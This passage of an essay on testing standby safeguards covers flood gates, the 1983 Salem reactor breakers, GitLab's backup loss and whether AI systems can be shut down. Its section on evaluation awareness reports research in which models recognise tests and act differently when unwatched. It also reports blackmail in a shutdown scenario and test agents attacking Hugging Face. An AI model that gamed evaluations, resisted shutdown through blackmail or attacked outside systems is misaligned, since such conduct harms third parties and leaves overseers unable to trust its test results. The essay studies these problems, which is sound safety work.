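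The last clause deals with a glass that has only one of the two properties it needs to break, but would gain the other as soon as someone struck it. Without the clause, the analysis would count the glass as fragile already, because the property it has would be part of the cause of the breaking. Lewis thought the glass isn't fragile until it has both properties.

The repair doesn't solve the problem of masks or mimics. A glass in packing material keeps its structure when someone drops the box but doesn't break, so the revised analysis implies that it isn't disposed to break. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that produces its sound, and this structure helps cause the breaking because the sound attracts the Hater.

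Lewis answered that these cases concern the exact stimulus and response. We can say that the glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it without its packing. We can also say that being fragile means being disposed to break by a certain direct, standard process, which doesn't include the Hater. He didn't think every disposition involves a direct process, since we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by damaging the body's defences so that other infections become fatal.

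The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a tension in this answer. Lewis relied on the principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions when he argued that the sorcerer's glass is fragile. But an unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is certainly disposed to break when struck, so by the same principle the packed glass is too. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen avoid the tension by giving up the principle and defending the simple analysis. They say the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* amends Lewis's analysis to deal with masks. In *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, Gebharter (2021) judged that no conditional account yet handled all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

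Lewis's analysis can help someone judge an option even though this dispute is unresolved. Lewis asks whether the gate would close if it stayed as it is now, which is roughly what an engineer finds out by examining it. The town also needs to know whether the gate will stay as it is when the river rises, and whether anything will get in its way. Lewis's answer about the packed glass is also useful for writing test reports. "The gate closes" is too vague, and a report should say how high the river was, what powered the motor and how long the gate stayed shut.

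### When the thing under test can recognise the test

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that turned on the full exhaust controls only when it detected the official emissions test. In ordinary driving, according to US regulators, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software worked like an electro-fink, a device imagined by philosophers that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed every time.

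Since 2025, researchers have found growing evidence that AI models can often tell when they are being tested. People have always been able to do this too. For example, restaurant staff clean more when they expect an inspector.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the question directly, they treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives a lower limit, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it. The researchers also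 had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

The UK AI Security Institute put more effort into realism in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a workplace where models acted as research assistants at an AI company. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. But in the scenarios that mattered, where models had an opportunity to sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

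Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a model that would sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. They also argue that a test can still be a fair guide when the model suspects it is being tested. If the model is suspicious because the task itself is unusual, it will probably be just as suspicious when the same task comes up in real use.

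A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, which it sometimes does. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that revealed both a plan to shut it down and an executive's affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but it sometimes did when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, as NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports. But in its assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that such signs seemed to have only modest effects on what the model did.

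A model's behavior can also depend on whether it apparently believes anyone is watching. Researchers in India gave 10 mostly older models a rule that conflicted with some value, such as sympathy, and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that rule-following differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The wording of the rules varied from value to value, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of the two.

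Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so evaluators can't treat every test result as a best case. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test about respecting warnings and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

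Noticing the test doesn't seem to have caused the gap, since telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. The model's guess about the purpose of the test did matter. Infobae reports that models respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test measured this, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also told models the purpose of the test, and success rose when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was incorrect. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only six models and the tests only approximately matched real cases. But the result suggests that an evaluator can't correct for models recognizing a test by subtracting a fixed amount, or even be sure of the direction of the error.

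If a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence about how it behaves otherwise. Suppose it passes all 100 tests. If it recognised none of them, the results would rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. If it recognised 80, the other 20 would rule out only a rate above about 14%. Evaluators could not tell from the 100 passes which case they were in.

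Some evaluators have decided that certain results aren't worth reporting. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had clearly recognised all three basic scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its conduct as a guide to real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model for the same reason. Withholding a result is better than reporting a pass, but it still leaves open how the model would behave in a real situation.

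### Making the test more like the emergency

Researchers at West Virginia University, who didn't work for Volkswagen, put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and their emissions were far above the limit. Volkswagen's software failed to hide the emissions because there was no official test for it to detect.

An unannounced test mainly guards against finks. If the town's maintenance crew doesn't know about Friday's inspection, the gate will be in its usual state when the inspector arrives. But somebody has to arrange the inspection, and the crew may hear about it. Even when a test is a complete surprise, its content can reveal that it is a test. Telling an AI model that a situation is real isn't enough either, since *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that such a statement didn't effectively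 convince the models it studied.

Testing under realistic conditions helps to rule out mimics and masks. A test of the gate should close it against a high river, at night, on whatever power supply would be left in a flood. OpenAI applied the same principle in July 2026, after incidents during internal use led it to pause a new model that worked on long tasks. It argued that tests should match the length and mix of tasks in real use, and it turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It says that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. Incidents are a good source of realistic conditions, but only of those that have already occurred, and a town cannot cause a flood to test its gate.

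Outside testers have less reason to want a pass, and they may try things that insiders wouldn't think of. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to review its internal alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will examine how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception. But outsiders can use only the information they receive, and their presence is often the clearest sign that a test is under way.

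It makes sense to combine the methods, because each may cover a gap that another leaves. Even together they don't reproduce the emergency, since a test that matched it in every respect would be dangerous enough to be an emergency itself. The tests also have to keep pace with the systems they are used on. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that a setting which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that its ways of measuring whether models recognize tests are imperfect, so models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anyone who holds a drill for shutting down an AI system has to allow for the possibility that the system recognizes the drill without their knowing.

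### Attempts that use up the option

A sailor can find out whether a distress flare works by firing it, but then she no longer has the flare. Fire extinguishers, airbags and doses of antivenom can also be used only once. Getting the best evidence about whether such an option works uses up the option.

If she has many similar flares, she can fire a few to learn about the rest. Suppose a boat carries 20, and she fires five chosen at random, leaving 15. All five work. If four of the 20 were duds, this would still happen 28% of the time, so the test doesn't rule out that many duds. If half were duds, it would happen less than 2% of the time, so the test is strong evidence against a box that bad.

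With only two flares, whether testing one is worthwhile depends on what she can do if it fails. Suppose the batch has a 90% chance of being good. Each flare in a good batch has a 95% chance of working, independently of the other, and no flare in a bad batch works. If she keeps both for an emergency, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will work. Testing one when she is already at sea would leave her with an 85.5% chance that the other works, so the test would make her less safe. But suppose she tests one in harbour and, if it fails, throws the other away and buys two from a different batch that is equally likely to be good. Her chance of having a working flare at sea is then 94%. A test that uses up part of the protection is worth making when there is still time to replace what it shows to be faulty.

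Other options can be lost by trying them, because people learn from the attempt. Locke's man might slip past his captors when they bring breakfast. If he tests this on Monday and they catch him, they will watch the door on Tuesday. Similarly, an opponent who has called a bluff is unlikely to believe it the next time. In such cases, a failed attempt doesn't show that the option was lost beforehand. The man may have had a good chance on Monday, been unlucky, and lost the option by trying.

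Scenarios for testing AI models can become less useful in much the same way, because evaluators learn less from reusing a scenario once a model can recognise it. The tests that Anthropic declined to report in full for Claude Haiku 4.5 were many variations on three scenarios, so recognising one variation would probably have helped the model recognise others.

People can test the parts of something even when there is only one of it and using it would destroy it. An airbag's control unit can check that the circuit to the inflator is complete without setting off the charge. This detects a broken wire but not a damp charge or a bag that has stuck in its housing. Makers test for those faults by firing other airbags from the same production line and assuming that the one in your car is like them. A government with a single chance to persuade nine others to close a fishery has no similar chances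 to test. It can ask each of the nine in private, but a minister who agrees in private hasn't yet had to tell her own fishermen.

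## How long an untested option can be relied on

A successful test of the town's flood gate becomes weaker evidence as it gets older. How fast it weakens depends on how often such gates break without anyone noticing.

### Faults in things nobody is using

A driver notices a flat tyre within minutes but can carry a flat spare for years without knowing it. The spare has a *hidden failure*, a fault in a standby function that goes unnoticed until somebody tries to use it. Smoke alarms and reserve parachutes spend nearly all their time on standby, so people find out whether they work only from a test or an emergency.

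In 1978, Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines wrote *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* for the US Department of Defense. They recognised only four types of scheduled maintenance task. Mechanics can inspect an item for signs that it is about to fail, rework it before it reaches a maximum age, discard it before that age, or look for failures that the crew has not noticed. A *proof test* is a deliberate use of a standby function to find such unnoticed failures. It cannot prevent the fault it finds, but it shortens the time people rely on something that no longer works.

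Proof tests are now routine in industries where a failed safety system could kill people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance that a system won't work when needed grows with time until somebody finds the fault and repairs it. Engineers usually calculate this chance using methods from IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems.

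### The chance that a standby function has already failed

Suppose that hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, so that a working gate is as likely to fail in one month as in any other. The chance that it has failed by a time t after a successful test is

1 − e^(−λt)

which is close to λt when λt is small. If the town tests the gate at intervals of τ, the chance of a hidden failure is about zero just after each test and climbs almost in a straight line to λτ just before the next one. A flood that could come at any time will on average meet a chance halfway between:

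average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a version from IEC 61508 that assumes repairs take little time compared with the interval between tests. This version applies only to functions needed at most once a year.

If the failure rate λ is 0.02 a year, about one working gate in fifty fails each year, and a gate tested yearly is broken about 1% of the time. With a flood every 20 years, the town would find its gate broken in about one flood in a hundred, or once in 2,000 years.

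If nobody tests the gate for ten years, the chance that it has already failed is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The average over those ten years, which an engineer needs to compare test schedules, is only about 9%, because the gate was probably working for most of that time. A mayor who hears at the end of the tenth year that the river is rising needs the 18% figure.

The next table gives the chance that a function has already failed, for three failure rates.

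| Time since the last successful test | λ = 0.02 a year | λ = 0.1 a year | λ = 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 5 years | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 10 years | 18% | 63% | 99% |

A steel gate might belong in the first column, but an arrangement that depends on one employee who knows the procedure could easily belong in the second or third, because employees change jobs more often than gates seize up.

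How long the town can rely on the gate also depends on the chance of success it requires. In the earlier example, a gate that hasn't seized closes on 95% of attempts. If the town requires a 90% chance that the gate will close, the chance that it hasn't seized must be at least 0.90 / 0.95, or 94.7%. At λ = 0.02, the chance that it hasn't seized falls to that level after 2.7 years. If the town required only a 50% chance that the gate will close, it could wait 32 years.

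The 32-year figure is unreliable because few things fail at a constant rate for that long. Metal corrodes faster once its coating has gone. Other losses follow particular events, such as a software update or the retirement of the last person who knew a password. If people know which events could remove an option, they should test it after each one instead of waiting for the next annual test.

### What a record without failures supports

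λ is hard to know for a particular gate, and people tend to infer too much from a clean record. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After n attempts with no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident, in the statistical sense, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. With fewer attempts, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is somewhat lower. Ten successes in a row, for example, rule out a failure rate above 26%.

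By the same reasoning, if a gate has gone T years without a hidden failure, the upper bound on λ is 3/T. Ten successful yearly tests therefore rule out only rates above 0.3 a year, which is fifteen times the rate in the example. To lower the bound to 0.02, the town would need 150 years of its own tests, or one year of results from 150 similar gates. Manufacturers pool their customers' records for this reason, though a gate on a muddy river may not be similar enough to one on a clean canal.

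If nobody has ever tried an option, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%. Any confidence that it works has to come from something other than its record, such as knowledge of its design or experience with similar things.

Using such knowledge is reasonable. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. Suppose the town has one gate that has passed all ten of its tests and another that has failed 15 of 100. The upper bound on the first gate's failure rate is 26%, and the second gate's observed failure rate is 15%. A council that compared these two figures might replace the first gate, which is probably the better one.

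### When testing does harm

If testing were free, the town could test the gate every hour. But suppose that each test puts the gate out of action for a time d, because engineers have to disconnect the motor. The gate is then unavailable for a fraction d/τ of the time because of tests, and for about λτ/2 because of hidden failures. Longer intervals reduce the first and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

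τ = √(2d / λ)

With λ = 0.02 a year and d = 4 hours, the best interval between tests is about 78 days, and the gate is unavailable 0.4% of the time. Testing yearly would raise this to about 1%, and testing weekly would be even worse, at 2.4%. The calculation assumes that a flood is as likely during a test as at other times. Testing in a dry month, with someone ready to reconnect the motor, would greatly reduce the risk from each test.

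Tests can also wear out the equipment. American nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety systems if the outside supply fails. For years, operators tested them with fast cold starts, in which the engine speeds up and takes its load before it has warmed up or oil has reached its moving parts. In December 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote in *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* that it shared the industry's concern about premature damage but needed more information. The following year, the NRC told plants that its staff had determined that these tests degraded the engines prematurely, and asked plants to run fewer of them.

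An NRC notice gives examples of such damage. In February 1985, an engine at the McGuire plant shut itself down because of low oil pressure. It later vibrated so badly in testing that operators stopped it, and four of its eleven main bearings turned out to be damaged. The notice also covers an engine failure at the Fermi plant, which the plant's owner attributed to poor lubrication during fast starts. According to the NRC's summary, its later guidance dropped cold fast starts.

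The dropped test was more realistic, since there is no time to warm up the engine in a real power cut. A gentler start reduces wear on the engine but leaves more doubt about whether it would start cold.

The response to a failed test can add to the wear. NRC's *Item B-56 Diesel Reliability* describes a proposed rule that plants should test a generator at least monthly, and more often if it had failed two or more times in its last 20 starts. But a generator that starts 98% of the time, the industry average the NRC later quoted, has a 6% chance of failing at least twice in 20 starts by bad luck alone. The rule would therefore have put some sound engines through extra starts, which could have made them unreliable if the starts were cold and fast.

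### Salem, February 1983

In February 1983, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically, and nobody noticed until it happened again three days later. The NRC staff's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) gives the fullest account.

The power that held the reactor's control rods above the core ran through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and stop the reaction. When instruments detected a dangerous condition, they cut the power to each breaker's undervoltage attachment, which was supposed to release a latch and open the breaker. Operators could also trip the reactor, or shut it down, by hand, which worked through the same attachments and also through a separate coil on each breaker, the shunt trip.

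There had been warnings at Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, where one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed to open when needed on 6 January 1983. Later in January, staff cleaned, oiled and readjusted the attachments on Unit 1 as well. A representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervised, but the work didn't follow the company's latest recommendations. On 20 February, both Unit 1 breakers opened correctly when the reactor tripped.

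On 22 February, the reactor was starting up at 20% power when part of the plant's electrical supply failed, and the water level in the steam generators fell rapidly. The operators decided to shut the reactor down. At almost the same moment, the automatic system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The operator who reached for the manual switch pulled its handle off and had to put it back on. Even so, he tripped the reactor only about three seconds after the automatic system should have.

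The reactor had shut down, so nothing seemed wrong with the shutdown system. According to the company's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), investigators concentrated on the reasons for the manual trip. The control room staff had also cleared the alarm panel without noting which signal had called for a shutdown. The company then restarted the reactor with the breakers that had just failed.

On 25 February, at 12% power, the water again fell too low and neither breaker opened. The operators doubted the alarms and checked other instruments before tripping the reactor by hand, 25 seconds after the automatic signal, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. They took about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed. The next day, in response to questions from an NRC team, the company looked more closely at the computer printout from 22 February and found the earlier failure.

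Nobody was hurt, and the reactor was at low power both times. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* explains that a failure to shut down can break the reactor's cooling system and lead to a meltdown. The NRC called the two failures the most significant events for reactor safety since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A-panel reports on failure at plant in New Jersey* (1983). In July, the NRC ordered changes at every operating plant based on NUREG-1000, a task force's report on what Salem meant for other plants (NRC, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, 1983).

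The company missed the failure at Salem because the operators did well on 22 February. When an operator prevents an accident by one means, the loss of another can go unnoticed. After any successful rescue, it is therefore worth checking the records for each safeguard that should have worked before the one that did.

More frequent tests might not have helped. The plant tested the two breakers in alternate months, which the NRC's staff judged ineffective. But the breakers went from working to failing within two days, which even a weekly test could easily have missed. The NRC's staff blamed wear, made worse by too little oil and poor maintenance. The plant had had no preventive maintenance programme since it installed the breakers, and the NRC's staff thought that operating them more often than their designers intended might have contributed.

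The manufacturer ran each new attachment 25 times, and the plant ran it ten more times after installation, with no failures. By the exact form of the rule of three, 35 successes rule out a failure rate above about 8% at 95% confidence. But the tested attachments were new and freshly oiled, while the old ones had failed after years of neglect. More usefully, the company agreed to test the breakers within the 24 hours before each startup. Anyone who knows when they will start to depend on an option can likewise test it shortly beforehand.

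### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and share their work. On the evening of 31 January 2017, one of its engineers was trying to fix a standby copy of the main database and decided to delete the copy's data and start again. He began deleting the main database instead, on a server whose name differed from the standby's by a single digit. GitLab (2017) reported in its first public account that he noticed the mistake after a second or two. By the time he stopped the deletion, about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

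In theory, GitLab had several ways to restore the data. One was a daily copy of the whole database, but Engineering Playbook's *GitLab 2017 — The Database Outage* explains that the copying program was the wrong version for the database and had been producing empty files. The system was supposed to email staff when a backup failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages, so the staff assumed the backups were working. Disk snapshots were in use for other servers, but nobody had switched them on for the databases. The standby server could not supply the data either, because the engineer had been trying to rebuild it.

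GitLab recovered most of its data from a snapshot that the same engineer happened to have taken by hand, for unrelated work, about six hours before the accident. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the company permanently lost changes made between 17:20 and midnight UTC, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Such snapshots normally ran once every 24 hours, so without this one the company could have lost up to a day of changes.

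If each of five backup methods has a 20% chance of failing, and they fail independently, all five will fail together only about once in 3,000 times, so a long list of backups is reassuring. But nobody at GitLab was responsible for checking that the backups could be restored, so a fault in any of them could last indefinitely. A message that the backup program has finished doesn't show that the data can be restored. The only real proof test is to restore the data onto a spare machine and check the result.

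### Putting a date on a hidden loss

People often need to know when they lost an option, not just that they lost it. If an inspector finds the flood gate seized, the town will want to know which winters it went through unprotected, and perhaps whose contract covered maintenance at the time.

The loss happened between the last successful test and the first failed one. If the failure rate is constant and low, it is about equally likely to have happened at any moment in that interval. The best single guess is the midpoint, which is off by an average of a quarter of the interval. That is three months for yearly tests and two and a half years for tests ten years apart. With the longer interval, the town may never be able to say who was responsible.

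At Salem, the last success was on 20 February and the first failure anyone noticed was on the 25th, a gap of five days. The old printout reduced the gap to two days. Detailed records can therefore narrow the interval long after the event, even if nobody understood them at the time. If GitLab had kept a list of the file sizes of its daily backups, it could have dated their failure to within a day by finding the first empty file.

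This method assumes that the loss happened once and was complete. The latches at Salem were sticking, and a sticking latch may release one day and jam two days later. Perhaps the chance of success had been falling for months, and both breakers worked only by luck on 20 February. In that case, the option was already lost by then, in the sense that its chance of success was too low, and the date of the last success isn't the earliest possible date of the loss. Several successes in a row would be much better evidence of when the breakers still worked.

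Repairs can also destroy evidence. By the time investigators examined the old attachments, somebody had apparently oiled all the available ones, and nobody could make them fail again. Anyone who needs to know when or why a fault arose should photograph the device, measure it and try it again before repairing it.

An interval also has to start from a last success. GitLab never switched on disk snapshots for its databases, so there was no such success. The company never had that option, so it didn't lose it in January 2017.

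### Testing the parts of an option

Many options are too dangerous, expensive or disruptive to test in full, so people test the parts they can. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that assuming a proof test reveals every hidden failure is overly optimistic for many applications, because a full test can be infeasible or even dangerous.

The fraction of hidden failures that a test can find is its *coverage*, C. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* splits the average probability of failure into two parts:

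Cλτ / 2 + (1 − C)λL / 2

Here L is the time until somebody replaces the equipment. Suppose the town tests the gate's motor every year but never closes the gate itself, and the test finds 70% of possible faults. With λ = 0.02 and L = 20 years, the average probability of failure is 0.7% + 6% = 6.7%, compared with 1% for a complete yearly test. Testing the motor every month would reduce the total only to about 6.1%. Keeping the yearly test and adding a complete one every five years would reduce it to 2.2%. Once people have tested one part of an option thoroughly, testing it again is usually worth much less than testing another part for the first time.

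Tests of parts can be as informative as tests of the whole if they cover everything that matters. Suppose closing the gate requires a telephone warning, an engineer with a key and a working motor, and that each has passed 30 separate tests. If the parts fail independently and nothing else can go wrong, these 90 clean tests rule out a failure rate above about 10% for the whole procedure, exactly as 30 complete drills without a failure would. The rule of three also gives an upper bound of 10% for each part, but adding these bounds to get about 30% for the whole is too pessimistic, because all three parts are very unlikely to be as bad as their bounds allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when people combine such figures.

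But other things can go wrong between the parts. The warning may go to a number that the engineer gave up last year. Nobody would discover this if the telephone test ended at the switchboard and the engineer's test began with her at the gate. GitLab's daily backup failed in a similar way, because the program and the database both worked but their versions didn't match. The parts may also take too long together, even if each is quick enough alone. If the warning, the drive and the motor take 20 minutes each and the river rises in 45, the town will flood even though every part worked.

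A link can sometimes be checked without a complete test. At Salem, the undervoltage attachment had to lift a bar on the breaker, so a slightly weak attachment might have worked on a smooth breaker but not on a stiff one. After the failures, the NRC had the company measure both the force the attachment produced and the force needed to lift the bar. The company had to treat the breaker as out of order if the attachment produced less than twice the force needed.

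An option can also depend on what people know, and that knowledge can lapse without anyone noticing. Operators at Salem were supposed to have memorised seven steps for shutting down the reactor if the automatic system didn't. After the two failures, all of them took a special course, and the NRC then checked five of their written tests, chosen at random. Only one of the five operators had listed the steps without error. The NRC's staff concluded that operators should walk through the steps in the control room until they got them right.

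Another danger is a *common cause*, a single fault or condition that disables several parts at once. Salem had two breakers because either was enough. If each fails independently at rate λ, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², which averages λ²τ²/3 over a test interval τ. A few days after the failures, Houston (1983) used this average in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* to calculate how often the plant should test its breakers. The NRC's target was a probability of no more than 3 in 100,000 that both breakers would be out of action. At Westinghouse plants, 21 breakers had failed in 220 reactor-years, so λ was about 0.095 a year, and the formula gave an interval of about 35 days.

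Houston also treated the pair as a single system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years, which gave an interval of 6 days. The two results differ so much because the first model assumed independent failures, while the second included the common-cause failure that had just occurred at Salem. Houston warned that both models might be grossly oversimplified, and one event is certainly weak evidence for a rate, but Salem had shown how risky it was to assume independence.

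The NRC's later analysis assumed that one breaker fails to open about 1.5 times in 1,000 attempts. If the breakers were independent, both would fail about once in 440,000 attempts. But the analysis also assumed that when one fails, the other has a 19% chance of failing too, because they share a design, a room and a maintenance crew. With that assumption, both fail about once in 3,500 attempts. A third breaker with the same design, room and crew would reduce that rate much less than an independent one would.

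A backup that works differently from the main system is usually better protection than another copy of it. The shunt trip had its own electrical supply and a simpler mechanism, and it worked on both days in February. The NRC reports that the automatic signal was later made to operate the shunt trip as well as the undervoltage attachment. Both devices still act on the same breaker, so neither can open it if it jams.

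## Whether AI systems can still be shut down

Whether AI can still be shut down depends on which people and which systems we mean, because no single switch stops all AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI in September 2026, he said the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*. It may mean that a company can withdraw a chatbot, or that governments could halt every advanced system in the world.

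*Shutdown capacity* is the ability of named people to stop a given AI system, by given means, within a given time. "Stopped" can mean several things, so it helps to specify which. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and running it to produce answers is called inference. A company can end its customers' access but keep running the model itself. It can end all inference but keep the weights, and restart the model the next day. Or it can delete the weights, which gets rid of the model only if nobody else has a copy. In an emergency, people usually need to end inference, and keeping the weights helps investigators find out what went wrong.

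The table sets out five options.

| Option | Who would act, and how | Deadline | Last known exercise | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one training run | The developer's staff, by ending the job on its computers | Before the model can do harm during training | September 2026, by OpenAI | Stopping a run that the company wants to continue |
| Withdraw one deployed model | The developer, by cutting off access | Within hours of an order or a serious alert | June 2026, by Anthropic | Withdrawing a model that essential services depend on |
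| Stop all of one developer's systems | Its executives, by ending training and inference in every data centre | Within hours, if the fault could be in any of its models | None known; OpenAI announced a partial pause in September 2026 | A complete stop, and how long it would take |
| Stop copies outside the developer's hands | Everyone who holds a copy, or the companies that host the copies | Before the holders make more | None known for an advanced model | Finding the copies and confirming that they have stopped |
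| Stop systems across countries | Several governments, by orders to the companies in each country | Before a developer elsewhere can cause the same harm | None known | Whether governments would agree, and could check on one another |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table, mainly because the lower rows require more people to act. Withdrawing one model may be enough if the danger comes from a fault in that model, but not if any of several companies could soon build something equally dangerous.

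### What companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, which only a small group of organisations could use. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic complied but objected that nobody had shown any harm. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after the company had added a safeguard.

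This is better evidence than a drill would be, because nobody staged it. The order came at short notice, and Anthropic's staff had to use their real controls on a service with, according to Perez, hundreds of millions of users. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few other businesses can have come to rely on it. It would be harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for two years. Anthropic also had no way to cut off only the users the order covered, so it had to cut off everyone. A government that knows this may hesitate to give such an order.

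OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Of the two, only the pause shows that staff can stop training already under way, because the postponed run had not started. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

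After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved, the Press Trust of India reported. Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. This is the closest any developer has come to stopping all its systems, but the pause did not cover OpenAI's other models.

Companies also stop models for ordinary reasons. They retire old versions, and training runs halt when hardware fails and then restart from a saved copy. People have stopped training runs and withdrawn models many times, in some cases only months ago, which is evidence that they still can.

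In all of these cases, though, the company had decided to stop, or at least to obey, and its own staff did the work. Even with the order about Fable 5, the government relied on Anthropic to do the switching off. The cases show that a willing operator can stop its own system, but they are weak evidence about what a regulator could do if a company refused, or about whether a company would stop while a rival was about to overtake it.

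OpenAI's rules also require a pause after a severe alert unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore don't have to prove danger before they stop a system. The rule should also produce useful evidence, because every severe alert that staff can't dismiss in time leads to a real, unplanned stop. If OpenAI published how many of these pauses occurred and how long each took to carry out, outsiders could estimate how quickly it can stop its systems, instead of relying on a few well-known cases.

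### Noticing in time

A stop can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time until the harm is done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.) The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, too late to stop the attack. Hugging Face's security team had already ended it without knowing where it came from, as Perez notes.

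The attack was over in about two days, but OpenAI took about nine to notice it, so even an instant off switch would have come a week too late. A 30-minute limit on deciding whether to stop the agents would not have helped either, because the 30 minutes begin only when there is an alert. But if an alert had come six hours after the attack began, and staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide and another hour to end the test, the agents would have stopped after seven and a half hours, with most of the attack still to come.

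OpenAI ran the test, so it could presumably have ended it. Whether OpenAI had lost the option of stopping the attack by 12 July depends on what its staff could have found out by the deadline. If checking that day's records would have revealed the attack, they had the option and missed it, like a man who could have found the back door by looking around. If checking them would not have revealed it, they were in the same position as the pilots flying to Norfolk Island, whose controls worked but who lacked the one report they needed.

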